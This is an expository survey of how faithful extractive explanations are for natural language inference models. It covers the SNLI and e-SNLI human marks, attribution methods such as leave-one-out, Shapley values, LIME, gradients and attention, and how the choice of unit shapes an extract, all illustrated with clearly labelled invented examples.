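# Faithfulness of extractive explanations for natural language inference models

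## What an extractive explanation of an inference label claims

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns one of three labels: entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes it false, and neutral if it does neither. Most current NLI models are neural networks that return a label without showing how they reached it. An extractive explanation tries to show this by identifying the parts of the input that produced the label, such as two words of the premise and one of the hypothesis.

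People find such explanations easy to read and believe, but that doesn't make them true of the model. The data that researchers use to judge these explanations has made it easy to confuse believability with truth.

### The labels and the human marks

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Much of this research uses the corpus, which contains 570,152 sentence pairs. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a photo's caption but not the photo. They wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets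 are sitting on a couch". The original caption became the premise, and each new caption became a hypothesis.

The photograph ties both sentences to one scene. Without that assumption, Bowman and colleagues point out, a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific need not contradict one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic, because there could be two boats. The labels are fairly stable, though neutral labels are less so. Four more people labelled each pair in a sample of about a tenth of the data. Including the original label, at least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed for 58%.

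SNLI has labels but no reasons. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, had 6,325 workers add them. Each worker saw a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label, marked the words that seemed essential to the label, and then wrote an explanation using at least half of the marked words in their original spelling. The rules differed by label:

| Label | Words the worker had to mark | What the written explanation had to cover |
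|---|---|---|
| Entailment | At least one in the premise | Every part of the hypothesis that does not appear in the premise |
| Contradiction | At least one in the premise and one in the hypothesis | At least one element of the conflict |
| Neutral | Words in the hypothesis only | At least one element that the premise leaves open |

The neutral rule was meant to stop workers from mixing up the two sentences, but it made the marks less informative. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of datasets of human explanations, shows a neutral pair in which the premise is "A shirtless man wearing white shorts" and the hypothesis has a man in white shorts running on the sidewalk. The marks cover "man" and "running on the sidewalk", and nothing in the premise. Those words alone don't show that the premise never mentions running. A pair is usually neutral because something is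 missing, and workers can't mark a missing word. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) found that the marks cover close to 40% of the words in entailment pairs but only 16% in neutral ones.

Researchers disagree on whether the marks are meant to be complete. Carton and colleagues expected them to include every relevant word, while Wiegreffe and Marasović took the marks in the same dataset to be possibly incomplete. The second reading seems right, because marking one element was enough for two of the three labels. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) calls the marks a side product of getting people to write sentences, though later papers used them as a gold standard.

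### Extracts and free-text explanations

An extract is the set of input units shown as the explanation. A unit is any piece of the input that gets a single score, whether a word, a span, a clause or a sentence. Attribution methods supply the scores, and the extract usually consists of the highest-scoring units. Papers also call an extract a highlight or a rationale, though some critics object to "rationale" because it suggests that the model had human-like intentions.

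A free-text explanation is a sentence or two that may use words from outside the input. Wiegreffe and Marasović show both an extractive and a free-text explanation for one e-SNLI pair labeled contradiction. In the premise, a white race dog is running on the track, and in the hypothesis, it is running around his yard. The extractive explanation marks words in those two sentences. The free-text explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard". The contradiction depends on this fact, which no selection of words from the pair states.

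Camburu and colleagues also point out that an extract does not show how the model related the words in it. If the extract consists of "person", "woman", "mountain" and "outdoors", a reader cannot tell whether the model learned that a woman is a person or that a person is a woman, which matters because entailment runs in one direction. The reader also cannot tell whether the model paired "woman" with "person" and "mountain" with "outdoors" or matched the words in some other way.

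Free text can therefore express more than an extract, but it is less closely tied to the model. A text generator trained on human explanations learns to write what people write, whatever the classifier is doing. *State over Tokens* (2025) makes a similar argument about the step-by-step reasoning that large language models write out: the text can read as a valid derivation and still omit factors that affected the answer. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites a comparison by Fayyaz and colleagues in which attribution scores were more faithful than the explanations that language models gave of themselves when prompted. An extract is also part of the model's input, so an experimenter can delete it, or delete everything else, and run the model again. These erasure tests have their own problems, but they test the model directly.

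### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions of plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process by which the model reached its output. Researchers usually measure an extract's plausibility by its overlap with the text that people marked, so in practice plausibility means agreement with the reasons people would give.

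Faithfulness has no simple measure. Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition of a model's "reasoning process", and researchers in each paper tested some property they thought a faithful explanation should have. Jacovi and Goldberg also argued against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so anyone who looks hard enough will find inputs on which it is wrong. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

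One SNLI pair shows that an explanation can have either property without the other. The premise is "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country", the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping", and the label is contradiction. In SNLI, the word "sleeping" appears mostly in contradiction hypotheses. A model that has learned this pattern might output contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains that word.

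Suppose an explanation of this model's label shows "inspects" and "sleeping". Readers would find it plausible, because a man cannot inspect a uniform while he is asleep. But it is unfaithful, because "inspects" did not affect the model's output. If the premise is replaced with one about a man lying in bed with his eyes shut, the model still outputs contradiction.

Suppose instead that the explanation shows only "sleeping", which is exactly what the model used. A person would reject this as a reason, because a word in the hypothesis can't be a contradiction without a premise to conflict with. The explanation is faithful but implausible, and it is the more useful of the two for checking the model because it shows that the model wrongly ignored the premise.

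The model is hypothetical but plausible. Camburu and colleagues report that an earlier classifier by Gururangan and colleagues, given only the hypothesis, predicted 67% of SNLI's test labels correctly, while guessing would get about a third right. Because of this hypothesis-only bias, a correct label is weak evidence that a model compared the premise with the hypothesis.

### What agreement with human marks can show

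Human marks don't work as a check on extracts for SNLI because, as the 67% figure shows, a model can reach the right label in more than one way, and some ways are easier than the one the marks reflect. If there were only one way, an extract that matched the marks would probably be close to what an accurate model used.

Jacovi and Goldberg object more generally that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Correct labels do not help either, since they bring in assumptions about what the model ought to do, and an explanation has to work for the model's mistakes too. In e-SNLI, for example, workers explained the correct label, with no model involved. If a model answers "neutral" on an entailment pair, the dataset has no human marks for that answer, and it would be strange to reward overlap with the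 marks for "entailment".

Training a system's explanations to agree with people's can hide the real cause of a prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2021), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, imagine a system with a selector that picks words from a film review and a predictor that classifies the review from those words alone. The review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "disappointed" only that it is so short. In their scenario, the system wrongly classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", and changing it to "Hawaii" would flip the output to positive. But the selector has learned to imitate people, who avoid giving "Iran" as a reason, so it passes on "disappointed". To the reader, the error then looks like an innocent mistake about that word.

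Low agreement also proves little. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn against assuming that each input has only one correct explanation. If a dataset records only one, a reasonable extract can score poorly because it matches a different correct explanation.

Measurements on inference models fit the argument. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested three language models on about 400 e-SNLI pairs each. For each pair, Basu and Chakraborty measured the extract's overlap with the human marks (the words in both sets divided by the words in either) and its faithfulness, which was the share of random word sets of the same size that the extract beat at preserving the model's output. The correlation between the two scores was below 0.04 in absolute value for all three models. Samples of that size gave them about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, so they could have missed a weak correlation.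 The faithfulness score also depends on how the experimenter removes words, which is a reason not to rely on this result alone.

Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, reached a compatible result using a faithfulness test that doesn't involve deleting words. They checked whether a multilingual model's attribution scores fell on matching words when the same premise-hypothesis pair appeared in two languages. Of the eight attribution methods they compared, the ones that did best on this test were not the ones that agreed most with people.

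### Enough, needed, and reasoned from

Extracts rarely come with a statement of what they assert, and readers fill the gap. Jacovi and Goldberg, in the 2021 paper, list six claims that a reader could reasonably attach to marked text, among them that it was sufficient for the decision and that it includes everything that informed the decision. For an inference label, three claims need separating:

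- These units were enough: given them alone, the model would return the same label.
- These units were needed: without them, the model would not return it.
- The model reasoned from these units to the label as a person would.

Either of the first two claims can be true without the other. If a review contains the word "great" twice and the extract includes one occurrence, that occurrence may be enough for a positive label without being needed, because the other is still there. Carton and colleagues show the reverse with an e-SNLI pair. The premise has a man sitting on a couch, the hypothesis has him "laying down" on it, and human annotators marked "sits" and "laying". A trained classifier's probability for the label it had given the full pair fell by about 0.998 when it was given only those two words, and by about 0.999 when it was given everything except them, so the words were needed but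 far from enough. Carton and colleagues attribute the first drop to the classifier not having learned the rule that a person would apply to the two words.

No set of units can establish the third claim. In the imaginary model above, "sleeping" is both sufficient and necessary for the label, but the model gets from the word to the label in a way that is nothing like how a person would.

A slightly longer pair, invented for the purpose, shows how the claims bear on whole clauses:

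- Premise: (1) "The match was called off at noon," (2) "because the pitch had flooded," (3) "and the players went home."
- Hypothesis: "The match was not played."
- Label: entailment.

Most people would point to clause 1. An e-SNLI worker would have had to mark at least one word of the premise, and "called off" is the obvious choice. Suppose an attribution method also returns clause 1 for a model that answers "entailment". The claim that clause 1 was enough is probably true, though we would have to run the model to be sure. The claim that it was needed is more doubtful, because a flooded pitch and departing players make an unplayed match likely, if not certain, and a model might well answer "entailment" from clauses 2 and 3 alone.

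As for the third claim, a person gets from clause 1 to the label by knowing that a match that has been called off does not take place. Clause 1 is also the only clause that shares "match" and "was" with the hypothesis. Camburu and colleagues cite work by Dasgupta and colleagues showing that high word overlap usually predicts entailment in SNLI, and that models built on one well-known sentence encoder rely largely on simple patterns of this kind. The same work found that negation words strongly predict contradiction, so the "not" in this hypothesis would push such a model toward contradiction. A model that used the meaning of cancellation and a model that counted shared words could both produce clause 1 as the extract.

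## How a unit's contribution to the label is scored

In the flooded-match example, an attribution method gave every clause an attribution score, a number meant to measure how much the clause contributed to the label "entailment". It then returned the highest-scoring clause, clause 1 ("The match was called off at noon"), as the extract. Researchers compute this score in several ways, and two of them can disagree about the same model and input without either containing an error, because they measure different things.

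The example is small enough that an experimenter can keep the hypothesis ("The match was not played") fixed and run the model on every combination of premise clauses. Clause 2 is "because the pitch had flooded" and clause 3 is "and the players went home". The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Premise clauses the model sees | Probability of entailment (invented) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
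| 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.92 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.92 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.80 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.94 |

In the formulas below, f(S) is the probability of entailment when the model sees only the units in the set S.

### Methods that delete units

Leave-one-out compares the full input with the input minus one unit:

LOO(i) = f(all units) − f(all units except i)

Clause 1 scores 0.94 − 0.80 = 0.14. Clauses 2 and 3 each score 0.94 − 0.92 = 0.02. For n units the method takes n + 1 runs of the model, and it needs no access to the model's internals.

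A negative score means the unit counted against the label, but some versions omit the sign. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) scored each word by the total variation distance between the outputs with and without it, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the label probabilities. This distance is never negative, so a word that supported the label can get the same score as one that opposed it.

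Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Imagine the clauses joining the premise one at a time in a random order. Each clause gets credit for the rise in probability at the moment it joins, and its score is the average credit over all possible orders:

φ(i) = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S plus i) − f(S) ]

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three clauses it is 1/3 when i comes first, 1/6 for each of the two ways of coming second, and 1/3 when i comes last. Clause 1 adds 0.70 if it comes first, 0.42 if it follows only clause 2 or only clause 3, and 0.14 if it comes last:

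φ(1) = 0.70/3 + 0.42/6 + 0.42/6 + 0.14/3 = 0.42

Clause 2 contributes 0.30 when it is added before clause 1 and 0.02 when it is added after, for an average of 0.16. The same calculation gives clause 3 a score of 0.16. The three scores add up to 0.74, the full rise from 0.20 to 0.94, while the leave-one-out scores add up to only 0.18.

The two scores differ because the evidence is redundant. Together, clauses 2 and 3 raise the probability from 0.20 to 0.80 without clause 1, but they add almost nothing when clause 1 is present. Leave-one-out tests clause 2 only with clause 1 present, so it gives 0.02. The Shapley value is 0.16 because it also counts the cases where clause 1 is absent. Leave-one-out is the right score for judging whether the label depended on clause 2 in this input, while the Shapley value is better for judging whether clause 2 contains evidence the model can use. Neither score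 shows whether clause 1 was enough by itself, but the table does, with f(1) = 0.90.

Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation because it needs all 2ⁿ selections of n units. Jain and Wallace give an average length of 14 tokens (words or pieces of words) for SNLI, and an input of that length has 16,384 selections. In practice, people randomly sample the orders in which units are added and accept scores that vary a little between runs.

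LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, takes a different route. It makes many copies of the input with random words missing, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear model to the results. The fit chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ over copies z of π(z) × [ f(z) − (w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ) ]²

where zᵢ is 1 if copy z contains unit i and 0 if not, and π(z) gives more importance to copies that resemble the original. Many versions add a penalty that pushes small weights to zero. The weights w₁ to wₙ are the attribution scores. Like leave-one-out, LIME needs only the model's outputs, but it typically takes hundreds or thousands of runs.

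The scores depend on the choice of π, which readers of a LIME explanation rarely learn. If the experimenter fits the linear model to all eight rows of the table and halves a row's importance for each missing clause, the scores are 0.33, 0.11 and 0.11. If every row has equal importance, they are 0.42, 0.16 and 0.16, which happen to match the Shapley values in this example. As π concentrates weight on nearly complete copies, the scores shrink toward the leave-one-out values.

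All three methods rely on the model's behaviour on altered texts, which can read strangely. For example, when "And the players went home" is the only clause kept from a premise, the model's prediction depends partly on whether the experimenter deletes the other clauses, masks them or replaces them with other text.

### Methods that use gradients

A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding vector. If the experimenter can see inside the model, they can compute the gradient of f with respect to that vector, which says how fast f changes as each number in the vector changes. The gradient-times-input score multiplies the two:

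GI(i) = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the vector of word i, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The result is a linear estimate of how much f would fall if the word's vector shrank to zero. One forward and one backward run through the model score all the words, which takes far less computation than deleting words one by one. The gradient score that Jain and Wallace used is the absolute value of this quantity.

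A gradient describes the slope at only one point, so it can miss a unit's contribution. Take a toy model with two units, a and b, whose output is the smaller of a + b and 1. When a = b = 1, the output is 1, and a small change in either unit leaves it at 1. Both units therefore get a gradient score of zero, although the output would be 0 if both were removed. Leave-one-out also gives both units zero, because they are fully redundant and removing either one leaves the output at 1.

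Integrated gradients avoids the problem by adding up slopes along a path. It starts from a baseline input x′, often a sequence of all-zero vectors, and moves in a straight line to the real input x:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In the toy model, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and 0 for the second half, so each unit scores 0.5. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), as Shapley values add up to the total rise. Software approximates the integral with tens or hundreds of steps, each of which requires one forward and one backward pass. The scores also depend on the baseline, which the experimenter has to choose. An all-zero vector and the points between it and a real word's vector don't correspond to words, so this method too depends on how the model handles inputs it never saw in training.

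### The target changes the answer

So far f has been the probability of entailment, but other targets are possible. The last layer of an NLI model produces one number per label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the three logits into probabilities:

p(E) = exp(z_E) / [ exp(z_E) + exp(z_N) + exp(z_C) ]

E, N and C stand for entailment, neutral and contradiction. An experimenter can explain the probability p(E), the logit z_E, or the margin of entailment over another label, such as z_E − z_N.

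In a classifier, a label's logit alone is a poor measure of a word's contribution, because adding the same amount to all three logits doesn't change any probability. A word that raises each logit by 2 would score 2 for entailment without affecting the label. The margin between two logits avoids this problem because any change common to both cancels out.

The probability turns out to be a blend of the margins. If ∂ stands for the gradient with respect to some word's vector, then

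∂p(E) = p(E) × [ p(N) × ∂(z_E − z_N) + p(C) × ∂(z_E − z_C) ]

The score weights each margin by the probability of the rival label. If the model gives contradiction a probability of 0.01, evidence that separates entailment from contradiction barely affects the score. All the scores also shrink as the model becomes more confident. A word that raises both margins at the same rate changes p(E) about a quarter as much at p(E) = 0.94 as at 0.50.

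The next table splits the remaining probability in the running example between neutral and contradiction, again using invented numbers. The last three columns give the leave-one-out scores under each target. A margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

| Clause left out | p(E) | p(N) | p(C) | Fall in p(E) | Fall in margin over neutral | Fall in margin over contradiction |
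|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 | | | |
| Clause 1 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 1.50 | 0.16 |
| Clause 2 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.12 |

Clause 1 explains why the model answered entailment rather than neutral, and clause 2 explains why it didn't answer contradiction. The ranking of the clauses reverses between these two comparisons, although the model, input and method are the same, so anyone presenting an extract needs to state its target. For a real version of this pair, the comparison with neutral would be more useful, since few people would wonder why the model hadn't answered contradiction.

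When a model gets a pair wrong, the target should usually be the label it returned. Scores for the correct label show what would have supported that label, which is useful but doesn't explain the error.

### The dispute over attention weights

The model computes one set of attention weights before it produces any label, so the weights are the same whichever label someone wants to explain.

In the recurrent networks of the 2010s, which read a text word by word, attention was a single step near the end. The network produced a vector hᵢ for each premise word, compared it with a vector summarising the hypothesis to get a number eᵢ, and then computed

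αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)  and  h = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ

The weights α are positive and add up to 1, and the weighted sum h feeds into the part of the network that chooses the label. Many researchers read a large αᵢ as a sign that word i was responsible for the output. The weights require no extra computation because the model already produces them. But since they're never negative, they can't mark a word as evidence against the label.

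Jain and Wallace tested this reading. They argued that faithful attention weights should rank words roughly as other importance measures do, and that changing the weights should change the output. They trained recurrent networks on sentiment, medical, question-answering and inference data. On SNLI they compared rankings of premise words using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between attention and gradients was 0.36 for neutral pairs, 0.42 for contradiction and 0.40 for entailment. Between attention and leave-one-out, it was 0.43 or 0.44 for every label. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.40 means the rankings agree on 70% of word pairs, compared with half for unrelated rankings.

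That is weak agreement, but SNLI is an awkward case for Jain and Wallace's argument. They note that on every other dataset, leave-one-out agreed considerably better with gradients than with attention, which made attention look like the outlier. The low figures for inference may therefore reflect disagreement among the measures as much as a problem with attention itself. Jain and Wallace also didn't treat gradients or leave-one-out as the ground truth.

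They suspected that the recurrent encoder was the cause. The vector it passes to the attention step for "inspects" may contain information about every other word in the sentence, but a heat map that colours "inspects" doesn't show this. When they replaced the encoder with one that processes each word separately, τ with gradients on SNLI rose to between 0.53 and 0.59.

Jain and Wallace tested whether changing a model's attention weights changed its output. They shuffled the learned weights at random, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the learned ones while leaving the output nearly unchanged. In one negative film review, the learned weights picked out "waste", but an alternative set picked out "was" and the output stayed at 0.01, which is firmly negative. They found many such cases across their datasets and concluded that a heat map of the learned weights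 could mislead.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to this experiment. A trained model computes its attention weights using parameters learned together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each input, without using those parameters. This gave them a lot of freedom, since a review might have 179 words, and so 179 weights to adjust, while the output was a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the first one false.

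Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a new model to imitate the original's outputs while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. This worked on IMDb film reviews. One such model had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, though its weights were almost as far from the original's as possible. The researchers then fed both sets of weights into a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. It scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and only 0.700 with the new model's weights, so the original weights had evidently captured something about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter still advised caution about treating attention as the one faithful explanation of a decision.

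They tested only binary classification of single texts and left NLI for later work. On some of those datasets, they found that the models hardly needed attention. Freezing the attention weights at equal values lowered F1 on a news-topic task only from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped that task from the later tests because weights that a model doesn't need can't explain much.

NLI models need their learned attention weights to predict labels accurately. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) shuffled these weights in two recurrent models on SNLI and on MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied kinds of text. SNLI accuracy fell from 75.7% to 34.7% in one model and from 78.1% to 36.4% in the other. On MultiNLI, both models fell from just over 60% to about 33%. The same shuffle lowered scores by around 4 points on single-text tasks. Vashishth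 and colleagues concluded that attention over one text only filters that text, and that attention is interpretable when it also depends on a second text.

This conclusion is stronger than the results support. With three labels, accuracies of 33% to 36% are about what guessing would give, and far below the 67% that a classifier can reach on SNLI from the hypothesis alone. The first model's design seems to explain this. The part that chooses the label receives only the weighted sum of premise vectors, and the hypothesis affects that sum only through the weights, so shuffling them removes the hypothesis from the decision. A version trained from the start with equal weights also scored 33.9%, as expected when the hypothesis can't affect the label. The experiment therefore shows that the weights carry indispensable information, but not that the most heavily weighted word is the evidence for the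 label. Such a model could in principle signal "contradiction" by giving the most weight to an otherwise irrelevant premise word.

Later results on inference data are inconclusive. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes a failed attempt to produce different weights on NLI using Wiegreffe and Pinter's imitation training. The original weights may be hard to replace, or the training method may not suit the task. Agreement between attention weights and gradients also depends on training. In *Attention Meets Perturbations* (2020), the correlation for a standard model was 0.764 on SNLI and 0.541 on MultiNLI. Training the model to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its attention raised these to 0.818 and 0.668 and improved accuracy by about a point. These coefficients may not be on the same scale as Kendall's τ, so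 they don't contradict Jain and Wallace's lower figures.

### LIME, Anchors and attention on e-SNLI

In *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference*, Thorne, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues (2019) compared three ways of explaining one recurrent NLI model that was about 81% accurate. They ran the first, LIME, twice per pair, once deleting premise words and once deleting hypothesis words. The second, Anchors, replaces words and searches for a small set of the original words that preserves the label as long as they stay in place. The third extracted every word whose attention weight exceeded a threshold.

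They also tried to improve the attention method by adding terms to the training objective that rewarded the model for concentrating its attention on few words and for selecting at least one word from each sentence, or none from the premise if the pair was neutral. As an upper comparison, they trained a tagger directly on the human marks.

The table gives F1 scores against the human marks in e-SNLI. F1 combines precision, the share of selected words that people had marked, with recall, the share of marked words that the method selected. The last row is calculated from the precision that Thorne and colleagues report for selecting every word.

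| Method | Seconds per pair | F1 on premise | F1 on hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention with a threshold | 0.01 | 19.6 | 39.9 |
| Attention with all the added training terms | | 22.2 | 57.8 |
| Anchors | 10 | 27.1 | 58.0 |
| LIME | 64 | 53.7 | 61.6 |
| Tagger trained on the human marks | 0.02 | 55.7 | 65.4 |
| Every word selected | | about 31 | about 52 |

Among the methods that had no access to the words people marked, LIME matched those marks most closely, but it took 6,400 times as long as attention. Thorne and colleagues measured the running times on a single processor thread, so only the ratio is of much interest today.

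Selecting every premise word, as in the last row, scores higher than both attention methods and Anchors. Plain attention had a precision of 20.0% on the premise, where annotators had marked 18.5% of all words, so it was hardly better than picking words at random. On the hypothesis, the added training terms greatly increased agreement with the annotators' marks, but one of those terms was the annotators' own rule for marking neutral pairs.

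These scores measure plausibility, so LIME's lead over attention doesn't show that LIME was more faithful. The tagger had the best F1 on both sentences. Thorne and colleagues observed that it tended to choose common words such as "man", "woman" and "dog", which people often mark, and that most of the words it favoured did not correlate strongly with any label.

### What changes with decoder models

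These experiments used models that are now dated. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the attention dispute mostly concerned small recurrent classifiers with a single attention step. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side. Current language models are mostly decoders, which write text one token at a time, and they have attention in every layer. LLaMA-3.2-1B, one of the small models in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), has 16 layers with 32 attention heads each, so it produces 512 sets of attention weights for every token it writes. Anyone who uses attention as an explanation must first decide which sets to look at or how to combine them.

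A decoder can do NLI if the prompt contains the premise, the hypothesis and a request for one of the three labels, which the model then generates as the next token or few tokens. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, note that generating a token amounts to a classification over the whole vocabulary, so any of the older methods still applies. The usual target is the logit of the generated token.

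The instruction "Answer with one label" raises the logits of all the label words together, so it can get a high score for the "entailment" logit without favouring "entailment" over "neutral". The probability of "entailment" is not much more reliable as a target, because the softmax covers the whole vocabulary and "entailment" can lose probability to "Entailment". The margin between the logits of two label words removes most of what the instruction contributes, and seems the better choice for NLI prompts.

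The list of methods has changed less than the models. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, worked with Llama and Mistral models and compared their new method with last-layer attention, plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, among others. Their method, Grad-ELLM, combines attention with gradients. In each attention layer, token i contributes a vector vᵢ multiplied by a weight λᵢ. The token's score in that layer is

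H(i) = max(0, Σ_c w_c × λᵢ × v_ic)

where c runs over the entries of the vector and w_c is the gradient of the target logit with respect to entry c of the layer's output. A token scores highly only if the layer attends to it and what it contributes pushes the target logit up. This gives attention the target that it lacks by itself. The formula sets negative totals to zero, however, so evidence against the label disappears. To avoid scores that fall almost entirely on a few tokens, Huang and Chan also replace the model's actual attention weights with a gentler rescaling of the same comparisons.

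Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, use the fact that a logit is the dot product of the model's final vector and a fixed vector for the target token. They carry the target token's vector backward through the layers, using linear approximations where a layer isn't linear. At the input, its dot product with each token's embedding is that token's score. This takes one forward and one backward pass, however many tokens or internal parts they score. In their erasure comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged attention from the last token did better than its reputation suggests, ranking second to their method and ahead of integrated gradients on reading-comprehension questions. They did not test on an NLI dataset.

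When a model writes out reasoning before it answers, input words can also influence the label through that reasoning, and ignoring this can distort their scores. As an invented example, suppose a model reads a premise word P and a hypothesis word H, writes one intermediate token R, and then writes the label. An attribution method divides the influence on the label as 0.2 for P, 0.2 for H and 0.6 for R. If the explanation leaves R out, P and H look equally important. But if the method attributes R itself 0.9 to P and 0.1 to H, then P's total influence is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74, and H's is 0.26.

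Walker and Ewetz do this calculation for every token the model writes. Negative scores made the sums unstable, so they first set these scores to zero and scale the influences on each token to add up to 1. They present the result as a simplified picture of how influence spreads through the text, not a description of the model's internal computation. For a model that answers with a single token and no reasoning, their method gives the same result as the older methods.

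### From scores to an extract

Readers usually see a few highlighted words rather than the list of scores, so a rule is needed to choose which words to highlight. The most common rule is to keep the k highest-scoring units, with k fixed for the whole dataset, often as a share of the text. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, used 20% of the words as the standard length on three datasets and 10% on the fourth. A variant keeps the run of k neighbouring words with the highest total score. This is easier to read, but a single run can't include words from the middle of both the premise and the hypothesis without including everything between them.

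In the running example, both leave-one-out and Shapley values return clause 1 when k = 1. When k = 2, clauses 2 and 3 are tied under either method, so the software has to drop one for reasons unrelated to the model. If it drops clause 3, the reader might conclude that clause 3 mattered less than clause 2.

A threshold lets the extract's length vary. With a threshold of 0.15, the extract contains all three clauses under Shapley values and none under leave-one-out scores. Because methods score on different scales, researchers have to tune the threshold, and the tuning criterion affects which units are extracted. Thorne and colleagues selected their attention models partly by agreement with the human marks on development data, which favours plausible extracts even before testing.

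Chrysostomou and Aletras chose the extract's length separately for each input. Their procedure masks the top-scoring word, then the top two, then the top three, up to a maximum, and records how far the model's output distribution moves each time. The extract is the set whose masking moved the output most. To save time on long texts, they increased the length by 2% of the tokens at each step, which made the search about seven times faster. The average extract shrank from 20% of the text to 15% or 16% on three datasets and from 10% to 7% on the fourth. The sufficiency scores of these shorter extracts, on a scale where higher is better, ranged from 0.7 to 1.2 times those of the fixed-length extracts and were more often lower than higher.

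They used the same idea to pick the best scoring method for each input, trying six and keeping the extract whose removal changed the output most. The resulting extracts were significantly more comprehensive than those from any single method on all four datasets. The improvement is unsurprising, because comprehensiveness measures the drop in the label's probability when the extract is removed, which is very close to what the procedure maximised.

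For the flooded match, the length rule would always select the maximum length. Removing clause 1 lowers the probability of entailment to 0.80, removing clauses 1 and 2 lowers it to 0.50, and removing all three lowers it to 0.20. A rule that selected the shortest extract that keeps the probability at 0.90 would select only clause 1.

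## Choosing the unit: words, clauses, sentences and pairs

The scores in the flooded-match example were for clauses because the premise was already divided into clauses. Dividing the same premise into words or sentences would give a different extract from the same model. With a long premise, the choice of unit also determines which scoring methods are computationally feasible.

Another invented premise is "Although the forecast was good, the pitch flooded overnight. The referee decided to call off the match, and the players went home." The hypothesis is "The match did not take place", and the model predicts "entailment". Each extract in the table contains the obvious evidence.

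| Unit | Extract | What the reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Word | "call", "off", "match" | How the model combined the words |
| Phrase | "call off the match" | Whether the referee's decision mattered |
| Clause | "The referee decided to call off the match," | Which of its words mattered |
| Sentence | The whole second sentence | Whether the players' going home mattered too |

Smaller units locate the evidence more precisely if the scores are right, but they can be hard to interpret. For example, the word "off" alone would tell the reader very little. Clauses are a reasonable compromise for long premises because a clause, like a typical hypothesis, usually makes a single claim.

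### Elementary discourse units

Linguists have a more exact notion of a clause-sized unit, the elementary discourse unit (EDU), which is the smallest piece in an analysis of how the parts of a text connect. According to the *Annotation Guidelines for Rhetorical Structure*, Marcu introduced the term in 2000 as an addition to Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), which Mann and Thompson had proposed in 1988.

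An RST analysis joins neighbouring units into larger and larger ones until they form a tree. At each join, the analyst names a relation, such as concession or purpose. In most relations one side is the nucleus, which is more central to the text, and the other is the satellite, which supports it. Some relations, such as sequence, join two nuclei of equal weight.

Analysts need rules for where an elementary discourse unit (EDU) ends. Carlson and Marcu (2001) wrote the rules for the RST Discourse Treebank (RST-DT), a corpus of Wall Street Journal articles, in the *RSTDT tagging ref manual*. Their basic unit is the clause, but they exclude clauses that are the subject or object of a main verb. SLSeg, a segmentation program from Simon Fraser University, has a similar rule, so it treats "I decided to leave the car at home" as one unit.

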